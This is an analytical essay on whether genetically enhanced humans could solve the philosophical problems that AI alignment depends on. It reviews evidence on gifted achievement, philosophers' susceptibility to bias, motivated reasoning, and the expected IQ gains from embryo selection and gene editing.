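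Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, treats time and memory as separate limits. Human knowledge has grown enormously over the past few centuries, but each person can still learn only about as much as before. So even the greatest scholar doesn't know most of what humanity knows, and nobody can see how it all fits together. A person with a better memory and a much longer working life would be less limited in this way, even if they never had a new kind of thought.

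Very few people work on some of the questions that matter most to the strategy. Dai writes that almost nobody else works on metaphilosophy. He describes four people in AI safety who have at least considered the subject. One expects an aligned AI to make uploading possible soon, after which the uploads can deal with philosophy. Another has an unpublished idea but is too busy to discuss it. The third keeps the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth thinks it is important but is better at something else. When so few people have tried, slow progress is poor evidence that humans are incapable. Slow progress on consciousness is better evidence, because philosophers have argued about it for centuries.

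The commenter who doubts that there is a right way to do philosophy also thinks philosophers get too little feedback. They argue that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against reality, and that someone might learn more about philosophy by building a company. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and asked for examples of people who had done it. The commenter replied that practical work had made them less confused about decisions and their own values, but named no philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way. The claim that philosophers lack feedback is more convincing than the suggestion that practical work would help. If philosophers can't tell when they have made a mistake, a cleverer philosopher may just go further in the wrong direction.

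### Whether a smaller step would be enough

Suppose that answers exist and that people lack the ability to find them. It still matters how much more ability they would need.

Walker's super-intelligent beings, as far above us as we are above apes, might be primates with brains of 2,200 cubic centimetres. By his figures, a great ape of human size would have a brain of about 400 cc, and humans have about 1,300 cc, so the steps from ape to human and from human to super-intelligent being are both about 900 cc. The second step is much smaller in proportion, though, since a human brain is 3.25 times the size of the ape's and 2,200 cc is only 1.7 times 1,300. Keeping the ratio would require a brain of about 4,200 cc. Walker grants that no scale exists for comparing the intelligence of different species, and that the organisation of a brain may matter more than its size.

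The genetic methods now proposed are less radical. They would mostly bring together in one person variants that other people already carry. Someone who reached Benson-Tilsen's target of 7 SDs would still have a human brain. Torres points out that a dog could never understand what a stock market is. A dog 7 SDs cleverer than average presumably couldn't either. Torres also mentions an estimate that repeated rounds of embryo selection could add nearly 130 IQ points, and hopes that enhancement will open up "entirely new libraries of concepts". But even a gain that large could strengthen the abilities people already have without giving them new concepts.

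McGinn distinguishes between closure and bias. If our minds are closed to a question, no amount of effort will answer it, and progress would require "entirely reshaping the human mind". If they are only biased against it, we find it unnatural but can still reach the answer by a roundabout route. For instance, we might use general reasoning to work out a language that no child could pick up by ear. Extra intelligence would help a lot with bias but perhaps not at all with closure, which is the explanation McGinn leans towards.

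Supporters of genetic enhancement should therefore hope that he is wrong. Benson-Tilsen thinks people today are merely too slow to solve these problems. He and Walker can both want cleverer philosophers, but evidence that human minds could never solve them would strengthen Walker's argument and weaken Benson-Tilsen's.

Chalmers discusses an argument by Peter van Inwagen that leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose answering the big questions requires a certain level of ability. Our lack of progress suggests that we are not far above that level, and it would be a coincidence if we were exactly at it, so we are probably below it. But it would also be a coincidence if we were only just below it. If the required level could be anywhere between ours and that of a being as far above us as we are above apes, a gain of a few standard deviations probably wouldn't reach it.

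Chalmers replies to van Inwagen that humans seem only just intelligent enough to do science and mathematics well, so the coincidence van Inwagen doubts has already happened for a vast range of questions. We may be at a point where a little more ability brings many more questions within reach. Chalmers concludes that nobody knows whether humans can answer the big questions. He thinks philosophers should assume they can and keep working, whereas Torres thinks most of them should work on enhancement.

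Different problems may require different levels of intelligence. A smaller increase should help most where people agree on the starting points and the difficulty lies in the length of the reasoning. As an invented example, suppose an argument has 50 steps. A thinker who gets each step right 98% of the time will get the whole argument right only 36% of the time. At 99.8% per step, that rises to 90%. A small gain in reliability, of the sort that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, could therefore make it feasible to work through a long argument correctly.

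Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, might be solved in this way. A predictor that is right 99% of the time shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes, so whatever is in the closed one, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. In Chalmers's survey, 31% of philosophers would take both boxes, 21% would take only the closed one, and 47% gave some other answer.

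Both sides accept the arithmetic. They can also write their decision rules as mathematics and work out how each rule would fare against predictors, blackmailers and copies of the person using it. Dai reports that he and others have made some progress on decision theory, though nobody has fully solved it. A rule that did well in all these cases, without absurd results elsewhere, would impress people on both sides, and exceptional mathematicians excel at looking for such rules. People who favour taking both boxes might still disagree, admitting that the other side ends up richer but saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. An engineer choosing a rule for an AI might be able to tolerate that disagreement.

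Greater intelligence seems less likely to resolve a clash of basic moral intuitions. Anna thinks that enough people having a mild headache is worse than one person being in agony for a year. Ben thinks that no number of headaches could be as bad. Anna argues that it is always worse if ten times as many people suffer a pain that is only slightly milder. Starting from the agony and repeating this step often enough, she arrives at a vast number of headaches that are worse than the agony. Ben can reject one of the steps, or he can deny that the last outcome must be worse than the first just because each is worse than the one before it. Both replies are odd, but he finds them easier to accept than Anna's conclusion.

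If Anna and Ben were cognitively enhanced, they would see all this at once. They might discover that one of their intuitions rests on a mistake. Perhaps Ben can't imagine a trillion headaches, and would change his mind if he could. But if they understood each other's arguments perfectly and still had conflicting intuitions, more intelligence would give neither of them a reason to change their mind.

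## What differences in ability among living people show

No strongly enhanced people exist yet, so nobody can check whether they would settle disputes like Anna and Ben's. The nearest evidence comes from people who are unusually able or highly trained. Researchers have followed very gifted children into middle age, tested professional philosophers for bias, and studied whether people who do well on reasoning tests fool themselves less than others do.

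Writing on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced researchers, a step or two beyond Einstein, to notice when they are rationalising or favouring evidence that suits them. The accurate confidence that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for depends on this. Scientists today often cling to pet theories until the evidence overwhelms them. Yudkowsky and Soares blame this on a human shortage of care and self-awareness that greater ability could remedy.

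### Achievement at the top of the range

There is good evidence that ability continues to matter at very high levels. Much of it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project led by the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow. It had followed more than 5,000 people by the time they published their review *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006). The researchers chose children by their scores on the SAT, a test for university applicants several years older. Ordinary school tests can't separate children within the top 1%, because nearly all of them get nearly everything right.

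Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1% in ability for 20 years. Even within this group, differences in ability at age 13 generally predicted who would earn a doctorate, a high income, a patent or tenure (a permanent academic post) at one of the top 50 American universities.

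The project's most able members had estimated IQs of 160 or more. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that by age 38, 142 of them (44%) held doctorates, compared with 2% of the general population. The group had also produced 392 refereed publications in science and engineering and 820 software contributions and patents, and 11.3% of its members had tenure.

*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) examined a second group to check whether the first group's achievements were a fluke. It covered 259 equally gifted people whom Duke University had identified as young adolescents. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 7.5% had tenure, including 4.3% at research-intensive universities. These figures are a little lower than the first group's but still far above average.

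Duke's group looks less impressive when compared with less exceptional members of the project. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), a blog post by a statistician who joined the project at age 11, quotes results for two of the project's older groups, in which 4.1% of people had earned tenure at a major research university. The figure for Duke's much more select group was 4.3%. The comparison is rough, because the older groups had about a decade longer to get tenure and grew up when academic jobs may have been easier to find. But it is a reason not to assume that achievement rises in proportion to IQ.

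The researchers measured ability before the achievements, so success can't have caused the high scores. But educated parents may have contributed to both, and an extraordinary score can itself get a child into better classes. If a programme raised a child's ability without providing these advantages, the child might achieve less than a naturally gifted child with the same score.

Patents and publications are also a limited guide to philosophical success. A working machine is evidence that its inventor was right about something, but two philosophers can both get tenure for brilliant defences of incompatible theories, at least one of which must be false. The results are therefore more encouraging for the engineering side of alignment than for the question of what an AI should value.

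They also suggest that ability alone wouldn't produce the people the strategy needs. Lubinski and Benbow found that spatial ability and an interest in investigation mattered alongside mathematical talent. If 10,000 enhanced people chose careers in the same proportions as the project's ablest members, about 1,100 would have tenure by age 38, spread across every academic subject. Very few would work on metaphilosophy unless someone persuaded them to.

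### Whether philosophers' judgements are more stable

Philosophers often test a moral theory against judgements about particular cases. If irrelevant details easily change those judgements, the tests are unreliable. Psychologists have shown that such details easily change ordinary people's judgements, and some philosophers have replied that their own training protects them. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) calls this reply the "expertise defense".

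In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also changed which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to do well. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two of three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, someone can stop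 it by pushing a hiker into its path. In the Drop version, someone can use a lever to drop a person onto the track.

Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average they gave Switch 3.2 if they saw it first, but 4.2 if they had just judged one of the other cases. Many people who saw Push or Drop first seem to have condemned it and then felt bound to treat Switch in the same way. The order therefore affected how many people rated the two cases as morally equal:

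| Participants and cases | Equal ratings when Switch came first | Equal ratings when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The ethics specialists look more suggestible than their colleagues, but there were only 99 of them and the difference could be due to chance. A firmer result is that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced the effect. Even philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were affected.

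Wording had an even larger influence. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described by how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

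Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other half, but the order and wording of the problems influenced their answers just as much.

The philosophers may have been responding reasonably to the wording. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect whether people saw a problem first or second, and it didn't. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

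Schwitzgebel and Cushman assigned the order and wording at random, so these caused the differences. But making a judgement in a minute or two is very unlike philosophical work, in which people spend months on a paper and colleagues look for mistakes in it. The effect of order on general principles was also inconsistent. In 2012, 62% of philosophers accepted a principle about harming people as a means after one order and 46% after the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%.

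Nearly all the participants were highly educated, so the comparison shows what training in philosophy adds, but not what greater intelligence would add. A supporter of enhancement could even welcome the result, since it suggests that training more philosophers of the present kind wouldn't be enough.

### How far experts agree

If philosophers were gradually finding the answers, we'd expect them to agree more over time. An October 2020 follow-up to Chalmers and Bourget's survey lets us compare philosophers' views 11 years apart. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. In ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some choosing more than one.

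They agreed more about some practical questions. Three quarters thought capital punishment was impermissible, and 82% thought abortion in the first three months was permissible in ordinary circumstances. Most thought that cats (89%) and fish (65%) are conscious, and 35% thought that flies are. Only 3% thought the AI systems of 2020 were conscious, but 39% thought that some future systems would be, and 27% rejected this.

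Among the philosophers who had also been in the 2009 survey's target group, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points between the surveys. These are net changes, so individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions. But there is little evidence here that another decade of work brings experts closer together.

A survey like this can show what respondents believe but not who is right. It also didn't measure their ability, so we can't use it to check whether the cleverest philosophers agree more than the rest. Agreement could also come from hiring people with similar views, and the same concern would apply to a small group of enhanced philosophers.

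### Ability and self-deception

Philosophers do seem to be good at catching mistakes that are easy to check. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues in which philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of easy sums with tempting wrong answers. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone can find that error by checking the sum, but there is no similar check for someone whose moral judgement depends on the order in which two stories are presented.

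Myside bias is the tendency to find and favour arguments for what one already believes. The psychologist Keith Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that across many kinds of experiment, its size has very little relation to intelligence. In a typical task, people asked to list arguments on both sides of an issue think of more for their own side, and this imbalance is about the same in people with higher and lower test scores.

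In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich writes that several other biases, including framing effects, are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. This condition matters because people who see both versions can notice that the answer should be the same, but in ordinary life they usually see only one.

These results count against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, but many of them come from university students, whose test scores vary less than the whole population's. A narrower range of scores makes a real relationship look weaker. If the correlation between intelligence and resistance to a bias were 0.3 in the population, it would be only about 0.16 in a sample with half the usual spread of scores. Researchers could easily overlook a correlation that small, although even a correlation of 0.3 is modest.

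Most people think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich found that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication had larger blind spots. These people generally did no better on tests of the biases themselves, so their greater confidence was not justified. This is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. However, people who are good at most mental tasks may reasonably guess that they are good at avoiding bias too, and they might correct themselves if shown their results.

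### Whether able people are better at rationalising

More worryingly, intelligence may make self-deception worse by helping people defend what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), in which Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults. They first measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then gave each person a small table of results from an imaginary experiment.

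Some participants in the experiment saw data about a skin cream. Suppose that 200 people who used it got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse (these figures are invented, but the problem was similar). People who used the cream were less likely to improve (71% did, compared with 83% of those who didn't use it), but someone who noticed only that 200 is the largest number could conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether crime fell in cities that banned concealed handguns.

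Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics. On the gun problem, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the data supported their political side than if it contradicted it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people stopped at the tempting answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they didn't.

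The finding has a poor record of replication, which matters because, if it were generally true, enhanced philosophers might be dangerously good at defending their prejudices. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Their sample was twice the size of the original and represented the population well, which answered Kahan's complaint that earlier replications used small, unrepresentative samples. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favoured their side. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not people liked the answer.

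Stagnaro and colleagues list ten independent teams that tried to reproduce the original finding. One team, in Australia, succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. One of the failures was *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), a study of 1,114 people that found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they read data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) mentions some earlier studies in which numerate people were less biased than others.

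The claim that cleverer people rationalise more therefore looks weak. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment, greater ability made people more accurate but didn't remove their bias. An enhanced researcher with the same pattern would get more answers right but still make more mistakes when the truth was unwelcome. Participants in these experiments also answered a question whose correct answer was printed in a table in front of them. People arguing about the value of happiness or justice have nothing comparable to limit how far they can follow their preferences.

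### Beyond the observed range

The strategy's targets are well above the range of ability that any of these studies cover. Benson-Tilsen is aiming for 7 SDs above the mean. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth comes closest, with about 320 people at 4 SDs or more. On a bell curve, only about three of them would be above 5 SDs, and almost certainly none above 6.

A trend within the observed range is an unreliable guide to what happens outside it. Even among people in the top half for numeracy, fewer than half solved Kahan and colleagues' skin cream problem, but 75% of those in the top tenth did. Researchers who had tested only less numerate people would have seen little benefit from numeracy and might have wrongly predicted that greater numeracy wouldn't help. Resistance to rationalising could likewise be almost unrelated to intelligence up to an IQ of 150 and then improve sharply.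 Yudkowsky and Soares may be right, but the existing data give no particular reason to expect such a change.

It is also a guess that achievement would keep rising with ability. Extra ability might not overcome slow experiments or the lack of any way to tell good philosophy from bad. Gifted people are rare today and often work with less able colleagues. Thousands of enhanced people working together might catch one another's mistakes, or they might share the same blind spots and reassure one another.

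Famous individuals don't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show that someone can reach the right theory from a few faint clues. But Einstein also spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics without success. Isaac Newton, presumably one of the ablest people of his century, devoted years to alchemy, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use as an example of people fooling themselves. With only a few such people in history, anyone can choose the episodes that suit their argument.

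If good judgement about one's own thinking is largely separate from intelligence, raising intelligence alone might not produce it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with regular feedback may reduce bias more effectively than general instruction in reasoning. Enhanced people could train this way on forecasts that can be checked within a year. If they were right about 70% of the time when they claimed to be 70% sure, others would have some reason to trust their confidence on similar questions. This test would be hard to apply to ethics, where there are no agreed answers to check theirs against.

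## Choosing and editing embryos

Benson-Tilsen's most trusted route to strong enhancement starts before birth, with a cell whose genome contains unusually many variants that raise intelligence. Fertility clinics can already do a weak version of this by choosing among a couple's embryos. Stronger versions would repeat the selection many times in the laboratory or rewrite the DNA directly, but nobody knows how to do some of the necessary steps safely in humans.

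### How a clinic scores an embryo

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them by a tiny amount. Geneticists look for them by collecting DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and checking whether people with more copies of each variant score higher. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of most variants. To calculate an embryo's polygenic score, geneticists multiply the number of copies it has of each variant by that variant's estimated effect, then add up the results. If variant A adds 0.2 points per copy and variant B subtracts 0.1, an embryo with two copies of A and one of B scores 0.3.

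To use such a score, a couple needs in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The clinic collects perhaps 10 to 20 eggs and fertilises the mature ones. After five or six days, a few embryos have grown into hollow balls of cells. Staff remove a few cells from each, read the DNA, calculate the scores and transfer the highest-scoring embryo to the womb. They freeze the rest in case the first pregnancy fails.

A score can reflect things other than the effects of DNA. If well-off families in one region share a variant, its carriers will do better on tests even if the variant does nothing. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that some early studies made this mistake, and recommends checking scores on siblings. Siblings share their parents and usually their home, and each inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on tests, family background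 can't be the reason. Parents also need to know how accurate a score is between siblings, because a couple's embryos are siblings.

### The gain from one round

The expected gain from choosing the top embryo is:

expected gain = expected best of n draws × within-family correlation × SD among siblings

The expected best of n draws is how many standard deviations (SDs) above the mean the highest of n random values from a bell curve lies, on average. For 10 embryos, it is 1.54. The correlation measures how closely differences in siblings' scores match differences in their ability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Siblings' IQs vary less than the whole population's, with an SD of about 10.6 points instead of 15. With a correlation of 0.3, a couple who choose the highest-scoring of 10 embryos can expect a gain of 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 4.9 IQ points, over an embryo chosen at random.

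The best published correlation is higher, and comes from a score developed by Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a correlation of 0.355 in 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The siblings took a test of only 13 questions, so luck affected their results and lowered the correlation. After correcting for this and adding 736 pairs of American children, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.448 with underlying ability. With that correlation, the formula gives 7.3 points for 10 embryos.

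Some earlier estimates were much higher and others much lower. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), estimated that choosing one embryo in ten would add about 11.5 IQ points. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), estimated a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the usual number of viable embryos from one IVF cycle.

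They disagreed mainly about how well anyone could predict intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom, who were estimating what a mature science might achieve, assumed an SD of 7.5 points among embryos. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their table, calls this conservative because siblings' IQs vary by 7 to 11 points. But the clinic would have to predict all of that 7.5-point spread from the embryos' DNA, which amounts to a correlation of 0.71 in the formula. Karavani and colleagues, who were estimating what a clinic could do in 2019, used a real genetic score. It explained 4.3% of the variation in a sample of young Greek men, a correlation of 0.21, and they applied it to simulated children of randomly matched couples.

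Applying the formula to all four correlations gives these gains in IQ points:

| Embryos | Expected best, in SDs | 0.21 (Karavani and colleagues) | 0.30 (example) | 0.45 (Herasight's score) | 0.71 (Shulman and Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 | 10 | 15 | 24 |

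A better score raises the gain proportionally, but extra embryos soon add little, since having a hundred times as many only doubles the gain.

There is also a limit to how good the scores can get. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, puts the most that anyone could gain from ten embryos at about 6 points, based on a large study of siblings in which common variants together explained 14% of the variation in test results. Herasight's figure of 7.3 points is higher because it is corrected for a short, unreliable test. The company's uncorrected correlation of 0.355 corresponds to 12.6% of the variation, just under 14%. The same correction would raise the limit to nearly 8 points if the tests in the sibling study were equally unreliable. In that case, the company has already got most of what common variants can offer, and further improvement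 would have to come from rare ones. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis first based on the science of 2016, calculates a limit of 9 points from studies of unrelated people, whose results may have been inflated by family background.

Real patients would gain less than the formula suggests, because the best embryo may not survive freezing and the second best may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients. It estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points, using a score that should have added about 3 points when selecting from ten embryos. Today's score might multiply those gains by about two and a half, but they would still be below 2 points. Young, healthy egg donors would probably do better than typical patients, many of whom need IVF because they have trouble conceiving.

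Parents also have no guarantee of getting the average gain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, a couple of average intelligence choose among ten embryos using a genetic score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. They can expect a child with an IQ of about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has roughly a one-in-four chance of being below average. The team also tested a height score on 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five. Guessing at random would have picked the tallest child in perhaps three or four families, so the score helped, but not much.

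### What the companies claim

RiotIQ, an intelligence-testing company, says in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* that Herasight customers who pick the smartest embryo are generally also picking a child with better mental health and a more prestigious occupation. Sibling comparisons support the claim about occupations, but the researchers compared unrelated children for mental health, so family background could explain some of that difference.

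Herasight has kept the exact formula for its cognitive score secret for commercial reasons, so other scientists can't check its reported figure of 0.448. Its researchers also built a second score from public data, which kept most of its accuracy when comparing siblings. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general finding that these scores mostly reflect direct effects of DNA than for the 0.448 figure. Herasight's score also works less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Among African American children it kept 64% of its correlation, which would reduce the gain from choosing among ten embryos from 7.3 points to 4.7.

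Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* says that the company's scores for 17 diseases are ready for use on embryos. It also says that customers can't easily judge companies that don't validate their scores and explain their methods. Herasight's own cognitive score meets only half of that standard. Validation is still unusual in this business. According to *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, researchers have tested very few disease scores within families.

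Doctors are more cautious. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* cites warnings from several professional societies that the method isn't ready for clinics. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared embryos chosen by a breast cancer score with those chosen by the usual quality grading. The two groups typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would noticeably change a child's health.

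Whether one round of selection adds 3 IQ points or 7 hardly matters for the postponement strategy. A gain of 7.3 points would raise the expected number of people above IQ 160 from about 32 per million to about 220. A million couples would therefore have to go through IVF to add fewer than 200 such people to the roughly 250,000 already alive. Strong enhancement needs a method far more powerful than choosing once among ten embryos.

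### More eggs and more rounds

Clinics can't safely collect many more eggs from a woman than they do now, so biologists would have to make them. They would turn skin cells into stem cells, which can multiply and become other kinds of cell, and then turn the stem cells into eggs. With 500 embryos and Herasight's correlation, the expected gain would be about 14 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes decades of steady progress on making eggs from stem cells, mostly in mice and rats but also in human cells. It cites researchers who thought in the late 2010s that infertile couples might benefit within five or ten years, but it also says that this kind of research has no reliable trends on which to base predictions.

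If biologists could make both eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could also repeat the selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Laboratory staff would choose the best embryos from a group, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would choose again, and implant an embryo only after the last round. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* traces the idea in its current form to Shulman in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom imagined that each round might take six months or less.

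They estimated that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to about 130 IQ points. Both this figure and their estimate of 11.5 points for a single round depend on far better prediction than anyone has achieved. Scaling the ten-round total down to a correlation of 0.45 gives about 80 points. Even that is probably too high, because many variants in a score are only markers, which people usually inherit together with a nearby variant that does affect the brain. Each new generation of embryos shuffles the DNA and can separate a marker from that variant, so after several rounds the laboratory might be selecting partly for markers that no longer predict intelligence.

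Repeatedly breeding related embryos with one another also brings harmful recessive variants together. Shulman and Bostrom therefore wanted either many donors or some of the selection devoted to removing these variants. With many donors, the final children would be only distantly related to any one donor, which would put off most parents. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, said in *New Paper* (2013) that iterated selection might be the only enhancement besides uploading powerful enough to change the odds of a good outcome from AI. MIRI was unsure whether the odds would improve, since cleverer people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

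Chromosome selection would produce a large gain in one step. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one of each pair, more or less at random. An egg that gets a good copy of one chromosome will often get a poor copy of another, which partly cancels the gain. Choosing the better copy of every pair from both parents would be like finding the best of 70 trillion embryos. If chromosomes were equally important and passed on whole, the child's polygenic score would be about 3.8 SDs above what the parents could expect by chance, compared with 1.1 SDs from choosing among ten embryos. With Herasight's correlation, 3.8 SDs would be worth about 26 points. But reading the DNA of an egg or sperm currently destroys it, and nobody has a working way to assemble a chosen set of chromosomes.

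In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen names the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on its DNA that help control which genes are active, as the main bottleneck. It affects nearly all these methods. A skin cell and an egg from the same woman have nearly the same DNA but very different marks, and the body normally resets the marks while it makes eggs and sperm. A laboratory could produce a cell with an excellent genome but the wrong marks, and an embryo grown from it might die or develop badly. Scientists don't fully know which marks a healthy embryo needs, or how to give them to a cell grown in a dish. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they might avoid part of the problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the right marks.

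### From 3 standard deviations to 7

Benson-Tilsen considers the genetic knowledge "already solved well enough". He starts from a polygenic score that explains just over 12% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. He then supposes that a laboratory produces a genome scoring 10 standard deviations above average. The child's expected IQ would be a third as far above average, at about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

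A genome 10 SDs above average needn't contain any variants that aren't already common in healthy people. If 10,000 variants each had the same small effect, and half of all copies in the population were the helpful kind, an average person would have 10,000 helpful copies out of a possible 20,000, with an SD of about 71. Someone 10 SDs above average would have roughly 10,700, an excess that chance almost never produces.

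The larger difficulty is that 50 points is less than half of his goal of 7 SDs, which is 105 points. To reach it, he would need a genome 21 SDs above average if the correlation stayed at a third, or a score that explained 49% of the variation if the genome stayed at 10 SDs. His 12% also comes from comparing people in general. If his score loses about an eighth of its accuracy between siblings, as Herasight's does, the 50 points fall to 44. Herasight's score would instead give about 67 points.

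He could reply that only some of the children have to reach 7 SDs. If a million children averaged 3.3 SDs above the mean and varied as much as other people do, about 120 of them would be above 7 SDs. If they averaged 4.5 SDs, as Herasight's correlation would allow, the number would be nearly 6,000. So a fairly small improvement in the score would greatly increase the number of people at the top. But these numbers assume that the bell curve holds that far from the mean, which is untested. Even if it does, a programme of 300 children would probably produce nobody at 7 SDs with the lower average, and only one or two with the higher.

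*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that clones of the most able living people would average 3 to 4 SDs above the mean, about as much as Benson-Tilsen's calculation gives, and making them wouldn't require a polygenic score. Cloning couldn't go any further, though, because a clone's genome is no better than the donor's. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* also predicts that hardly anyone would use cloning, which is illegal in many places.

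### Rewriting the DNA

Scientists could edit the variants directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination. In the classic method, a tool called CRISPR cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and scientists try to get the cell to repair the cut with a new sequence. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, the tool may cut in the wrong place, the cell may insert or delete the wrong code, and occasionally a whole chromosome goes missing. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place.

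Newer tools called base editors and prime editors change DNA without breaking both strands. In one experiment on ordinary body cells, prime editing caused fewer than one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits. Researchers at Columbia University and the company Genomic Prediction reported efficient and precise base editing in human embryos. But one of them, Dieter Egli, told Undark that scientists have not tested these tools extensively in human embryos.

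Even a good editor may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, leaving a mosaic of cells with different DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look perfect while others contain a serious mistake. In a 2020 report, the American national academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society wrote that it was "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell before pregnancy. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos and now works for a biotech company, thinks the right team could solve this in a few years, at least for particular diseases.

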